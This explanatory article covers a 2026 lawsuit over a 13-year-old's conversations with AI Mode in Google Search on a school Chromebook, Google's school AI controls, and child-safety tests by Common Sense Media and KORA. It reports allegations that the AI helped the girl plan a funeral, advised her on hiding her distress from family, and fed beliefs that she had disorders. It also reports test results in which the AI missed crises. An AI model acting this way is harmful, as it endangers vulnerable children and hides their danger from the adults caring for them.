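# How AI in Google Search reached a student whose school had blocked Gemini and ChatGPT: the "Emma" lawsuit and Google's new school controls

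## Google's AI tools on school Chromebooks and the settings that govern them

In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, called Emma in court papers, sued Google over months of conversations that they allege she had with the company's AI on a school Chromebook. They say the school had blocked two chatbots, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, but could not switch off the AI in Google Search. Anyone can check most of what a school could and could not switch off against Google's help pages, though what happened to Emma is for a court to settle.

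### The accounts and the products

A Chromebook is an inexpensive laptop built around Google's Chrome browser. Schools that provide Chromebooks generally also use Workspace for Education, Google's package of school accounts and software, which includes Classroom, Docs and Drive. Each student gets a managed account, a Google account that the school creates and controls. The school's administrator manages these accounts through a web control panel called the Admin console. There, the administrator can turn Google services on or off separately for each group of students or staff, and can also set rules for the Chrome browser.

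Google sorts the services in this package into two main classes. Core services, including Gmail, Classroom, Drive and now Gemini, come under an education contract and carry no advertising. Additional services are consumer products, such as YouTube and Google Maps, that a school may let students use with their school accounts. Google's ordinary consumer terms cover most of them. In primary and secondary schools, new additional services start switched off, while new core services may start switched on. Google classes its search engine as an additional service called "Search and Assistant". Leaving this service off does not remove Google Search, so it does not by itself keep students from the AI in Search.

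The AI comes in three products. The Gemini app is Google's stand-alone chatbot, with its own web address and its own switch in the Admin console. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google Search places above its ordinary results. Google explains in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that they appear automatically when its systems determine that generative AI would be especially helpful. AI Mode is the conversational part of Search. Google says it splits a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once and combines what it finds into a single answer with links. Users can then ask follow-up questions. AI Mode accepts typing, speech, images and PDFs.

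The name "Gemini" is somewhat confusing because it refers to both an app and the family of AI models behind it. Google also uses these models to run AI Mode, so if a school blocks the Gemini app on a student's laptop, the student still gets answers from a Gemini model when using AI Mode.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, reported in its 2026 risk assessment *Google Search* that attaching a photo or file to any search automatically moves the user into AI Mode. It also found that since May 2026, every AI Overview has ended in an "Ask Anything" box that opens AI Mode. A student can therefore begin with an ordinary search and be in a chatbot conversation moments later without having looked for one.

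### When search AI reached school accounts

Accounts give different minimum ages at which students were allowed to use AI in Google Search, mostly because they describe different countries, months or versions of the product.

AI Overviews came first. In December 2024, Google offered them in the United States to anyone old enough to manage their own Google account and to "some Google Workspace users". In dozens of other countries, it offered them only to people over 18. That same month, Google told school administrators that students under 18 in the United States were getting AI Overviews on some searches with their school accounts. By March 2026, Google had extended them to under-18 school accounts in "some countries and territories", and by June its general help page listed them as available to all users wherever the feature existed.

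AI Mode is harder to date. Google released it in March 2025 through Search Labs, its programme for experimental features. Tech Edition's *Google expands AI Mode with new features and wider access* reported that users at first had to be 18 or older, in the United States, and enrolled in Labs. Search Engine Land's *Google releases AI Mode in the UK* says the general US release, which required no enrolment, started in mid-June 2025. PPC Land's *Google extends AI Mode to Workspace accounts in the US* reports that Google executive Nick Fox announced on 2 July that Workspace accounts would get it too. The rollout was gradual, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says AI Mode Rolling Out To Workspace Accounts* (2025) describes an error message that Google fixed on 8 July.

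But Workspace is also the name of Google's package for businesses, and PPC Land wrote only about business users. The trade press did not say whether the July rollout included schools, and students under 18 in particular. Google did not settle the question in its guidance for schools either. In both the March 2026 and August versions of its age rules, it told administrators what under-18 accounts could do with AI Overviews and Search Labs but did not mention AI Mode.

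A second source of confusion is that Google ran two versions of AI Mode at the same time, a general one that anyone sees on the search page and an experimental one in Search Labs. According to Google's *"AI Mode" in Search Labs*, users of the experimental version must be at least 13 and have a personal account; school accounts cannot join. The general version had no such conditions. Google's June 2026 help page gives no minimum age for it and reserves only some extras for adults, such as image generation and answers tailored to a user's history. A teacher who had read that AI Mode was closed to school accounts had very likely read about the Labs version.

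Children were using the general version by the middle of 2026. Common Sense Media tested it between 19 May and 1 July on accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, and it worked on both. These were family accounts, not school accounts, though the nonprofit also lists school-issued Chromebooks among the devices where AI Mode was available. AI Mode most likely came to students' school accounts after July 2025, during the 2025–26 school year, but Google's help pages don't support a more precise date.

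### What the Admin console could switch off

The Gemini app had the clearest control. Google told administrators that the generative AI settings in the Admin console govern the app and its related tools. Until 2025, a student had to be at least 13 to use the app with a school account. On 20 June 2025, Google opened it to school accounts of every age and made it a core service for all its education users (*The Gemini app is now available to all education users*, 2025). A school could turn the app off for its accounts. In 2026, Google turned Gemini on by default in schools, but the setting still worked the same way. ChatGPT is another company's product and has no switch in Google's console, so a school has to block it by its web address.

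Neither block affects the search page. The misleadingly named "Search and Assistant" setting controls who can use Search *with their Google Account*, according to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*. When an administrator turns it off, students can still search, roughly as if they were signed out. They get no personal results and nothing is saved to their account, but they still get "some Search features, including Lens and AI Overviews". Lens is Google's tool for searching with a picture. In November 2024 the page named only Lens in that sentence, and by July 2026 Google had added AI Overviews.

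The evidence for AI Mode is less direct. Google's help page on AI Mode says that users without saved history can still open it but can't resume earlier conversations. Directly below, the page says that history is unavailable to Workspace users whose administrator has turned off Search and Assistant. This suggests that AI Mode still worked for those accounts, but without a memory of past sessions. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* presents the same setting as the way to stop Google from keeping a student's search history. If AI Mode did keep working, an administrator who turned the setting off to remove the AI would only have lost the account's record of what the student had asked.

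SafeSearch is Google's filter for explicit material, mainly pornography. It is on by default for signed-in students under 18, and an administrator can enforce it from the Admin console or, for people who are not signed in, through a rule in Chrome. It filters search results but does not turn off AI Overviews or AI Mode. Common Sense Media had SafeSearch on in all its test accounts through more than 2,600 interactions, and both features kept producing answers.

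Age designation is the broadest of the account settings. Google treats every user in a primary or secondary school as under 18 unless the administrator says otherwise, and restricts many features for those users. For example, they can't comment on YouTube videos, join public Google Groups or enter Search Labs, but AI Overviews remain available. Google also bars under-18 school accounts from any service that lacks its own on/off control. AI Mode had no such control, so this rule might have blocked it, but the rule applies to services, and Google evidently regards search AI as part of Search. It calls AI Overviews "a core Google Search feature, like knowledge panels" (the fact boxes that appear beside some results) and tells users that they cannot turn AI Overviews off.

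In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a school administrator requested a control for restricting AI Mode. The school had asked the administrator, who managed Google accounts for its children and adults, to restrict the feature. The administrator had already configured the controls on the Gemini app, but complained that students could still reach "the same chatbots" through an even more prominent button on every Google Search page. By the administrator's account, Google Workspace support confirmed after a long chat that the existing controls for managed accounts offered no way to restrict AI Mode.

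A user called Taz replied that AI Mode was a consumer feature that the Admin console couldn't control, and suggested sending the request to Google through the console's feedback button and the support desk. Until Google acted, Taz wrote, the school could only block the relevant addresses on its network or in the browser, which was "not granular" and might interfere with ordinary searching. Nothing identifies Taz as a Google employee, and we have only a secondhand account of Google's side of the support chat. Both the post and the reply also describe AI Mode as a Search Labs feature, which fits the Labs version better than the button the administrator complained about. Still, their main point agrees with everything Google itself published, which documented a switch for the Gemini app but none for AI Mode.

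### Browser rules, blocked addresses and outside filters

Taz's fallback had some basis, because an administrator can set rules, called policies, for Chrome on every laptop the school manages, and at least two of them concern AI. Google's guide to AI in Chrome lists GenAiDefaultSettings, which covers generative AI features in the browser such as Gemini in Chrome, an assistant that can use the content of the page a person is viewing. The other, AIModeSettings, is narrower. According to Pureinfotech's *How to disable 'AI Mode' in address bar and new tab*, setting it to 1 removes AI Mode from Chrome's address bar and from the search box on a new tab. *Disabling Google Chrome AI Mode for Student Devices*, a help page for the school mathematics program ST Math, gives steps for turning off AI Mode in the address bar across a school's Chromebooks.

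Google uses "AI Mode in Chrome" to mean the shortcuts in the browser's address bar and new-tab box, but AI Mode itself is on a website. In January 2026, forum user YakovVoloch reported setting both policies and still finding AI Mode in the search bar on google.com (*Removing completely the Use AI mode from Google search widget*, 2026). The forum's community manager replied that the policies seemed to be working as intended for the browser, and that changing the search page required using the Workspace service settings.

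According to the school administrator, Workspace support had said those settings could not do it. The community manager also suggested that AI Overviews were "often tied" to certain personalisation options in the Admin console. That tentative suggestion, made on a forum for people who manage company devices, conflicts with Google's flat statement that users can't turn AI Overviews off. Google also says the summaries remain even when the whole Search and Assistant service is off. YakovVoloch was also asking about unmanaged browsers, so his test is not a clean one, but it matches Google's description of the policies.

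Schools can also block sites by address. Chrome's URLBlocklist policy stops users from opening any address on a list and leaves the rest of the web alone, according to Google's *Allow or block access to websites*. Adding gemini.google.com to that list puts a second block on the Gemini app but does not block AI Mode. *Google Search AI Mode block web access*, an article on the forum of the security company Netskope, reports that a trace of the traffic showed AI Mode running on google.com/search, the same address as every other Google search, rather than on gemini.google.com.

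An AI Mode search has a short marker, "udm=50", later in its address. A filter that can read the whole address can look for that marker and block the page while letting other searches through. Broadcom's *Edge SWG policy to block AI Mode search* contains such a rule for the company's network filter, along with a longer one meant to force searches back to the regular kind. Broadcom said only that the rule should work "as of now". A school could also try this without an outside filter, because an entry on Chrome's blocklist can include a marker of this kind as well as a site's address. Blocking the marker is the nearest thing to a control that removes AI Mode and keeps the search results, but it is a workaround, because Google can change the marker at any time.

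Such rules had mixed results. In another Netskope forum thread, *How do you block the AI Mode button in Chrome*, an administrator who already had a rule blocking AI Mode could not remove the button from the search bar. Someone suggested the udm=50 pattern, but it reportedly did not help. The marker is also in a part of the web address that encryption hides from the network, so the filter must either decrypt students' traffic or run on the laptop itself. A filter that works only on the school's network stops working when a student takes the Chromebook home.

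AI Overviews pose a different problem because they appear within the results page, so there is no separate page to block. The same Netskope thread gives a pattern for a background address from which the summary supposedly loads (google.com/async/folsrch). A filter could in principle block that request without blocking the rest of the page, but Google does not confirm this on any of its pages. Google offers a "Web" filter that shows plain links and no AI Overview, but the person searching has to choose it after each search, so it is little use to a school trying to keep a 13-year-old away from the summaries.

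To fill this gap, some companies sell schools third-party filters, software that blocks pages or parts of pages on students' devices. xFanatical's *How to block AI Mode in Google Search* is partly an advertisement for one, and its premise is that the Admin console has no official setting for disabling AI Mode in Search. xFanatical profits if schools believe this, but the school administrator also reported hearing it from Google.

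The table sets out what each measure did to the three AI products and to ordinary search results during the 2025–26 school year.

| Measure | Gemini app | AI Overviews | AI Mode | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app switched off | Stopped | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| "Search and Assistant" switched off | Stayed | Stayed | Apparently stayed, without saved history | Stayed, as if signed out |
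| SafeSearch enforced | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed, minus most explicit material |
| Under-18 designation | Stayed, with some features restricted | Stayed | No rule published for the general version | Stayed, with SafeSearch on |
| Chrome's AI policies | Stayed | Stayed | Lost its browser shortcuts; stayed on google.com | Stayed |
| gemini.google.com blocked | Stopped | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
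| Outside filter or Chrome blocklist entry aimed at "udm=50" | Stayed | Stayed | Stopped in some setups; the button could remain | Stayed |
| Google Search's address blocked | Stayed | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The last row shows that an administrator could add Google Search's address to Chrome's blocklist, which would remove the AI along with the rest of the results page. A school that wanted to turn off Search entirely had to block the address this way, because the switch named for Search did not do so. Google documented no switch that removed the AI and kept the results.

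Common Sense Media wrote in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that no parent, administrator or student could turn off the AI in Search. That was true of Google's own settings, but it is slightly too strong for AI Mode, because a school had some chance of blocking it with Chrome's blocklist or an outside filter, as long as Google didn't change the marker. To avoid AI Overviews as well, a school had to use a filter that could remove them from the results page or give up Google Search. Google didn't announce new settings for schools until November 2026, the week of the family's lawsuit, and planned them for 2027.

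## How AI reached Emma after her school blocked Gemini and ChatGPT

In *Feature Request*, a school administrator describes switching off the Gemini app and then finding that students could still reach the same AI from the search page. Emma's parents allege that their daughter reached it this way, with far worse results. This section gives their account, taken from the complaint, their lawyers' statements and press reports. No court has ruled on any of it. According to *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, the full chat records are not public, so people outside the case cannot read the quoted messages in context.

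### The family's account

Emma was a seventh grader with top grades who played music and belonged to the Girl Scouts. She had no history of mental illness, according to the complaint, and her school required her to use a Chromebook.

Emma "was not able to access Google's Gemini app, nor OpenAI's ChatGPT" because her school had blocked both, the news agency AFP reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). She could still use Google's search engine and the AI tools in it. AFP stated this as fact, without attributing it to the complaint or the school, and did not say how the school set up the block. The family's lawyers did not mention the block in their press release, which stressed that Emma never went looking for a chatbot.

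Emma came across AI Mode in autumn 2025, through Google Search on the Chromebook, and at first asked it mostly about schoolwork. *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives this detail and attributes it to Reuters. If this is right, AI Mode was working on at least one under-18 school account in the first months of the 2025–26 school year, a fact missing from Google's help pages. The Next Web reported that Google had made AI Mode available to everyone immediately, including school accounts, but the trade press described a gradual release in 2025.

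The lawyers describe Emma's first encounter with Google's AI in two slightly different ways. In the press release on *Emma v. Google* (2026), EdTech Law Center's page about the case, they write that the AI "first appeared, unbidden, in response to an ordinary search". Further down, Julie Liddell, the firm's founder, says AI Mode "just showed up in her search results one day". AI Overviews are the part of Search that appears unasked, while a conversation in AI Mode takes a click or a typed follow-up. Most likely Emma saw a summary or an AI Mode button on a results page and tried it. The family's point still holds, since she would have been doing what Google invited her to do on that page.

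Emma began using the AI heavily in December 2025, the month Google released a new model called Gemini 3 Flash. She went from writing about schoolwork to writing about family relationships, stress and self-harm. Many of her messages described anxiety and depression, according to the Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026). Over January and February she became convinced that she had several major psychological disorders, a belief her parents blame on the AI's answers. They also allege that the AI gave her information when she asked about ending her life, advised her on hiding her distress from family and friends, and helped her plan a funeral.

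By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month, in sessions that ran late into the night and started again when she woke up. Even 2,000 a month would be about 65 a day, though the lawyers say "exchanging", which may include the AI's replies. The lawyers say she once asked the AI how to stop "my addiction of asking ai random questions".

On 13 February she had started a Google Doc titled "Funeral", and she kept returning to it over the next month, allegedly with the AI's help. On 17 March the school's monitoring software, which scans students' activity for signs of danger, flagged the document. Her mother was away from home that evening. After a warning reached the parents, she logged into Emma's school account and saw her daughter writing a suicide note in Google Docs, in real time. Emma's father intervened. Her parents immediately took her for an emergency psychiatric evaluation,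 and she now has therapy every week, according to the New York Times story in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). (In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988.)

### One question, three places to type it

Suppose a student with a laptop and account set up like Emma's wants a chatbot to answer a question about a history assignment.

She first tries the Gemini app by typing gemini.google.com. If the school has switched the app off for her account in the Admin console, Google recognises the account and denies her access. If the school has put the address on Chrome's blocklist, the browser won't load the page.

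Then she tries ChatGPT, which the school can block only by its address. Chrome, or a filter on the laptop or the school's network, finds that address on a list of forbidden sites and stops the page from loading.

Finally, she types the question into Google Search. The browser opens google.com/search, which the school allows because students use it to look things up. Google's systems classify her question as one that an AI-written answer would help with, and they put an AI Overview, which resembles a chatbot's answer, above the search results she asked for.

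In July 2026, PBS described two ways to reach AI Mode from there. AI Mode has its own tab, in the same row as "News" and "Images", and asking a follow-up question to an AI Overview opens it automatically. So when the student asks for a simpler explanation, she enters a conversation in which the AI keeps track of her earlier questions. She is still on google.com/search, so a filter that checks only which site she is on can't distinguish a long conversation with the AI from a series of searches.

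In autumn 2025, not every AI Overview ended in an "Ask Anything" box yet, so Emma may have started from the AI Mode button on the search page instead.

The school's blocks worked. Emma could not open the Gemini app or ChatGPT, and she did nothing to get around either block. AI "bypassed" the school's block only in the sense that it reached her by a route the block did not cover.

AI can also reach students through Gmail, Docs, Drive and other Workspace services, because Google builds Gemini into certain editions of them. These features are on by default, but they have separate settings, so an administrator who found them could at least turn them off. The settings overlap, so if an administrator turns Gemini off in Drive and Docs but leaves it on in Gmail, a user can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet they own. None of the reports on the lawsuit describes Emma using these features.

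### Could the school have switched it off?

The family alleges that Google built AI Mode and AI Overviews into Search with no way to turn them off. The New York Times reported that school administrators had made the same complaint about both features.

Parents also had no documented way to remove the AI from Search and keep the ordinary results, even on accounts they managed themselves. Family Link, Google's parental control service, lets them turn the Gemini app on or off for a child. But the documented controls for a child's use of Search cover explicit content, recommendations, saved activity and access to Search as a whole, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*.

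Google does not really dispute this. In November 2026 one of its executives told the Times that schools still could not turn off AI altogether in Search because "search and AI are deeply integrated". The family's claim is therefore accurate about Google's own settings. But Emma's school could have tried to block the AI without Google's help, either by giving up Google Search or by using a browser rule or an outside filter to block only the AI.

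Andrew Liddell, another of the family's lawyers, told AFP that schools should switch off Google Search for as long as it includes AI Mode, unless Google makes the AI safe for every student. Common Sense Media had already recommended in July that students stop using Google's AI-powered Search until schools could disable the AI, The Next Web reported.

Turning Search off is technically easy if the administrator blocks the search address instead of relying on the "Search and Assistant" switch. The block must cover only that address, because Docs and Classroom also have google.com addresses.

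The practical burden is much greater. A school that blocks Google Search has to find students another way to look things up, and other search engines also have AI answers that someone would have to check. Liddell's own firm joined a class action in Texas on 1 December 2026 over the AI in Google's school products. In the press release for that suit, Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), the lawyers accuse Google of having made its search engine "virtually irreplaceable through antitrust violations", which makes Liddell's advice sound hard to follow.

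These positions are compatible, because a school might accept a serious loss to avoid a worse one. But Emma's school would have had to make that choice in the winter of 2025–26, before the warnings. Common Sense Media published its findings four months after the alert about Emma, and Liddell gave his advice in November. To act in time, an administrator would have had to take Search away from every student because of a feature that Google's age rules for schools did not mention. Few schools would have done that, so I don't think it was a realistic alternative.

 

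Blocking the AI separately from the rest of Search would have been less disruptive. xFanatical advertises its Safe Doc filter as a workaround for AI Overviews, but the page is undated, so it is unclear whether a school could have bought the filter in time to help Emma.

The school may have been able to block AI Mode without buying anything. Emma's late-night and early-morning sessions mean that she used the Chromebook at home, and AFP reported that she could not open ChatGPT, without limiting this to school. If ChatGPT was also blocked at home, the block was probably in the browser or in a filter on the laptop, since a filter on the school's network only would not have worked there. With that kind of block, the school could have added a rule for "udm=50", the marker in AI Mode's web address, and kept the ordinary search results.

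To use this workaround, an administrator would have had to notice that AI Mode had reached students' accounts, learn about the marker from forum posts or other companies' help pages, and keep checking that the rule still worked. The lawyers say the school's monitoring software was misconfigured, which suggests that the school was not checking its outside software that closely. The rule would have left AI Overviews in place, but the months of conversation at the centre of the complaint took place in AI Mode. Still, it is hard to blame a school for missing a workaround that Google had not documented.

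According to 凤凰网, the family also alleges that Google put Gemini into its school products without adequately informing schools and parents of the risks. The allegation is stronger for AI Mode than for AI Overviews, because Google had at least told schools in December 2024 that students were getting AI Overviews.

### What the adults could see

According to the complaint, Emma's parents did not learn until mid-March that she had access to Google's AI. She could reach it only through the Chromebook, so they could not have noticed her using it on a phone or a family computer. If they had asked the school whether students could open Gemini or ChatGPT, the school could have truthfully said no.

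In the lawsuit, the parents argue that Google gave some students access to AI features by default, without their parents' knowledge or permission. Google does require permission for some other features. For example, it tells schools to get parental consent before a student under 18 links a school account to a Google Assistant device for Voice Match, which recognises a person by their voice.

The school's monitoring software gave it a better view than the parents had, but the software flagged the "Funeral" document when it was already 32 days old. None of the reports describes it flagging Emma's conversations with the AI, even though she allegedly told the AI that she was planning her own funeral. The reports do not name the software or explain whether it could read AI Mode conversations. The software may have sent earlier alerts that nobody acted on, which would fit the lawyers' description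 of it as misconfigured, but the reports mention none.

The complaint, quoted by Bot Mutiny, alleges: "At no time did Google's products issue an alert of any kind." Google says that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm, and that the company has worked with medical professionals on features that direct young users to urgent help. Such features depend on the child to act on them, whereas on 17 March a warning to adults led to the rescue.

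Accounts differ on who received that warning first. AFP reported that the school notified the parents, and the Times reported that the school sent them a message saying Emma was in "imminent danger". According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the alert allowed school staff to intervene. But EdTech Law Center says a former counsellor alerted the parents. The counsellor had left the school nine months earlier and was still receiving alerts because the software was misconfigured.

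These accounts may describe the same events in different detail. A reporter who read that a counsellor had passed on the school's alert might well write that the school had notified the family. The lawyers' account is the most specific, and they had little reason to invent it, because a faulty school alert system gives Google someone else to blame. The counsellor, who no longer worked at the school, probably did receive the alert and contact Emma's parents. It is unclear whether anyone still working there also received it, or whether the parents' warning depended entirely on a former employee.

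### The chat records

The parents also allege that Google withholds records of students' AI conversations. Their lawyers say people with ordinary consumer accounts can see their whole search history and complete, formatted transcripts of their conversations with Google's AI. For student accounts, the lawyers say, Google "suppresses this information", so schools and parents cannot find out how children are using the AI.

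The family must have obtained some record of Emma's messages, because the lawyers quote several of them and estimate how many she exchanged each month. The lawyers' point is that a student account did not offer the complete, readable transcript that a consumer account would have.

Google's help page on search history for school accounts partly supports them. It describes a new setting, Search Services History, that saves a student's searches along with "generative AI responses" and any images, files or recordings from the session. Students can look through this history, delete it or stop Google from saving it. The rollout starts in November. This almost certainly means November 2026, eight months after the alert about Emma, because Google expects to reach Britain and much of Europe in 2027.

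The page has only indirect evidence about the period before that. Google notes that Web & App Activity, an older setting for saved activity, is not available to under-18 school accounts. This is consistent with the allegation that students lacked a history that other users had. It does not show whether Google kept the conversations on its own systems and withheld them, as the word "suppresses" implies.

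The new setting would give students much of what the lawyers say they lacked, but the page describes no way for administrators or parents to read the history. A parent who logged in with the child's password, as Emma's mother did, would find whatever the child had not deleted.

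## What independent tests found in Google's search AI

Even without Emma's full chat records, researchers can test the same kind of AI by sending it messages a distressed child might write. Common Sense Media did this with AI Overviews and AI Mode in early summer 2026. The complaint also cites tests by KORA, a research project that measures how safe AI models are for children.

### What Common Sense Media tested

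Common Sense Media used a parent account to control the settings for its fictional 11-year-old but left its fictional 15-year-old without active supervision. Robbie Torney, who leads the group's AI assessments, said it tested "the safest version of search available" (Klein, 2026, *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*). The AI behaved much the same on both kinds of account, so the researchers pooled the results.

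About a quarter of the 2,600 interactions concerned mental health. The rest covered homework, history, current events, bias, relationships and faked images or voices. AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments, half of them maths problem sets and half humanities essays, with answers ready to hand in. Torney told Klein that other Gemini products sometimes push back on such requests, but AI Mode did not.

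The researchers also checked more than 2,100 of the sources the AI cited. They rated only 30% as high quality, such as government agencies, universities and peer-reviewed research. Another 29% came from Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites where no editor checks posts. Google displayed both kinds in the same format. When testers repeated a history question word for word, the answer changed in an important way 43% of the time.

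For the mental health tests of each feature, the researchers selected 214 prompts in which the user clearly disclosed symptoms, dangerous behaviour or an acute crisis. They counted how often the AI gave a crisis hotline or told the user to get medical help. AI Overviews did so 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%. The results varied a lot by topic.

| Topic of the message | AI Overviews gave a hotline or medical referral | AI Mode gave a hotline or medical referral |
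|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Drugs and alcohol | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Mania | 11% | Not given |

Some failures were more serious than leaving out a phone number. AI Overviews treated one veiled suicidal message as a request for technical help with an email account, and it reassured a user who described a symptom of an eating disorder. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023.

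Google's search AI failed all five of Common Sense Media's tests for severe harms, which the group calls "Red Lines": encouraging suicide or self-harm, sexual exploitation (including faked images), access to dangerous substances, reinforcing delusions, and disordered eating. The pass mark for recognising a clear crisis is 95%. The group set it below 100% because human crisis workers also miss some cases.

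The group says AI Overviews caused the failure on suicide in Google's search AI. That result doesn't describe AI Mode, where Emma allegedly had her conversations, which scored 96% on suicidal thoughts, just above the pass mark.

Common Sense Media gave the two features together its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk". It does not average its scores, so a severe harm that happens often enough results in the lowest rating, however well the product does elsewhere. The rating also reflects schools' inability to turn the features off. The group had rated the Gemini app for schools "High Risk", one step better, partly because schools could turn that app off.

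### Google's reply

Google rejected the findings, saying the report tests "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). It also said it could not reproduce or verify many of the responses (Grabenstein, 2026, *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*). Google told Klein that it could have been harmful to assume that someone who entered an ambiguous query was in a mental health crisis.

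The charge of ambiguity is partly fair for the indirect messages, which plenty of people might type on a bad day. It is weaker for the 214 prompts behind the overall scores, which the researchers chose because they thought the need for help was clear. Common Sense Media also argues that offering a hotline to someone who doesn't need one does no harm. That is probably right, but the evidence is indirect, because the studies it cites are about asking people whether they have suicidal thoughts, which is somewhat different from showing a crisis number after a gloomy search.

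Google's failure to reproduce the responses doesn't show that they weren't real, because the AI often gives different answers to the same question. Common Sense Media says it often ran prompts several times for this reason. It also showed Google a draft before publication, and Google said it had made changes to address some of the prompts, so anyone who tried those prompts afterwards might have seen the corrected version. The obvious way for Google to answer the criticism would be to publish safety results for children by age group, which it does not do.

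Google also said that "parents have controls to turn Search off". Family Link does let parents do this, but the child then loses the ordinary search results too. It would have been little use to Emma's parents, because her school controlled the account.

### Why the test can't say how often children meet these failures

Common Sense Media ran a stress test, deliberately sending the AI difficult messages to see whether it would fail. eWeek points out that the test does not measure how often children come across harmful answers.

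How often the AI misses a crisis when children use it depends on how many of their messages describe a crisis and how many of those the AI misses. The test gives only a rough idea of the second number, because adults wrote the prompts and chose which ones to count.

As an illustration, if one in 10,000 of an average child's messages described a clear crisis and AI Mode missed 23% of those, as it did in the test, it would miss about one crisis message in every 43,000 messages the child sent. If another child sent 2,000 messages a month and one in 100 was about a crisis, AI Mode would miss four or five crisis messages every month.

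Even if Google is right that the prompts don't reflect how people normally use Search, the product could still be dangerous for a small number of children, and Emma's parents say she was one of them.

Only the AI companies know how many messages of this kind children send. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, a post on KORA's results, Herlin asks the companies to share anonymised data on how children use their products.

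### KORA's test of Gemini 3 Flash

The complaint relies on KORA, which the family's lawyers describe as an independent, nonprofit research initiative, for its claims about the safety of Gemini 3 Flash. KORA's test is open-source, so anyone can inspect the code and run it.

AI models carry out nearly every step of the test. In the default setup that KORA publishes with its code, one model writes short situations in which a child might come to harm, and another expands them into detailed scenarios. A third plays the child in a conversation with the model being tested, with three messages from each side. Another model then grades the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary. The scenarios cover about 25 risks and three age groups. Emma would fall in the oldest group, ages 13 to 17.

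According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint says Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenage mental health appropriately only 7% of the time. Herlin's post broadly supports the first claim, reporting that the Gemini 3 models did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it includes neither percentage.

According to the post, the 32 models that KORA tested scored an average of 28% for handling mental health. If the complaint's 7% figure is right, Gemini 3 Flash scored about a quarter of an already poor average.

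It is also unclear what the 7% measures. KORA has three grades, so the percentage depends on whether "adequate" counts as a pass. In a press release on EdTech Law Center's page about the case, the lawyers say the model got failing marks on "dozens of metrics" for youth mental health and passed only three. Three passes out of about 43 would be 7%, so the two descriptions may refer to the same result. If so, the sample was small, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%. That whole range would still be below the average for all models, but it is too wide to rely heavily on the exact figure.

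Koetsier reports in *Gemini 3 Just Scored 100% On A Critical Test* that Gemini 3 was the first major model to score 100% on another test, CARE, which measures how AI responds to self-harm and mental health crises. The model tested may not have been Gemini 3 Flash, and CARE does not specifically test how AI treats children. Still, the lawyers' description of Gemini 3 Flash as Google's "most dangerous AI model yet" is based on one way of measuring danger.

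### Did KORA test what Emma was using?

KORA tested the model on its own, through the kind of connection software developers use, rather than in AI Mode or a school account. AI Mode adds Google's own instructions and safeguards, searches the web for material to use in its answers, and sometimes gives only a list of links. These differences could make its answers safer or less safe than those in KORA's tests.

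KORA considers this difference important enough to need a separate test. For *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, it tested 11 apps as a child would use them, with each company's filters and settings in place. The judge failed 47% of the 1,144 conversations. The post does not mention AI Mode.

KORA tested each model twice, once normally and once after telling it that the user was a child of a certain age. Every model did better when told the age, by 26 points on average, but by only 14 points for psychological and emotional safety. Reports on the complaint don't specify which version of the test produced the complaint's figures.

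Google treats students' school accounts as under 18 by default, so in principle it could tell AI Mode that these users are minors. Common Sense Media saw little sign that it did. The search AI gave much the same answers to test accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, and when testers using them mentioned drugs or alcohol, it never pointed out that they were underage.

Gemini 3 Flash probably generated many of the answers Emma received from AI Mode between the model's release and March. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash* dates the release to 17 December 2025, and Google announced at the time that the model would become the default in AI Mode. The lawyers make a weaker connection, saying only that Emma's heavy use began in the same month as the model's release.

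That model can't have written all the replies, because Emma had been using AI Mode since the autumn. If her heavy use began in the first half of December, an older model was answering her at first. Google should be able to tell from its records which model answered each message.

Common Sense Media may have tested a newer model than the one Emma used. Google released the successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 19 May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, and the testing began the same day. AI Mode's 96% on suicidal thoughts might therefore be higher than the model Emma used in the winter would have scored.

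### How the results compare with the family's account

Neither group tested a school account, but The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"* reports that Google confirmed the AI experience was the same for all users. A student who opened AI Mode on a school Chromebook in early summer 2026 would therefore most likely have got the same kind of answers as Common Sense Media's testers.

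Common Sense Media's main measure was whether the AI offered a hotline or a medical referral. An answer can include a crisis number and also help a child plan a funeral or hide her distress, so a 96% referral rate does not rule out the harms that Emma's parents allege.

The AI allegedly convinced Emma that she had disorders, but the crisis tests mainly checked for the opposite mistake, missing a disorder. Google's warning about assuming a crisis applies more to this part of the complaint than to the hotline scores. An AI that is too quick to suggest illness could hurt a worried 13-year-old, though a referral to a doctor would be much better than a diagnosis.

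Emma allegedly talked to the AI for months, but the tests were much shorter. KORA's conversations with the model had three messages on each side, and Common Sense Media's testers ran short series of related prompts. KORA admits that short conversations miss effects that develop over weeks of use, such as a bond that forms slowly.

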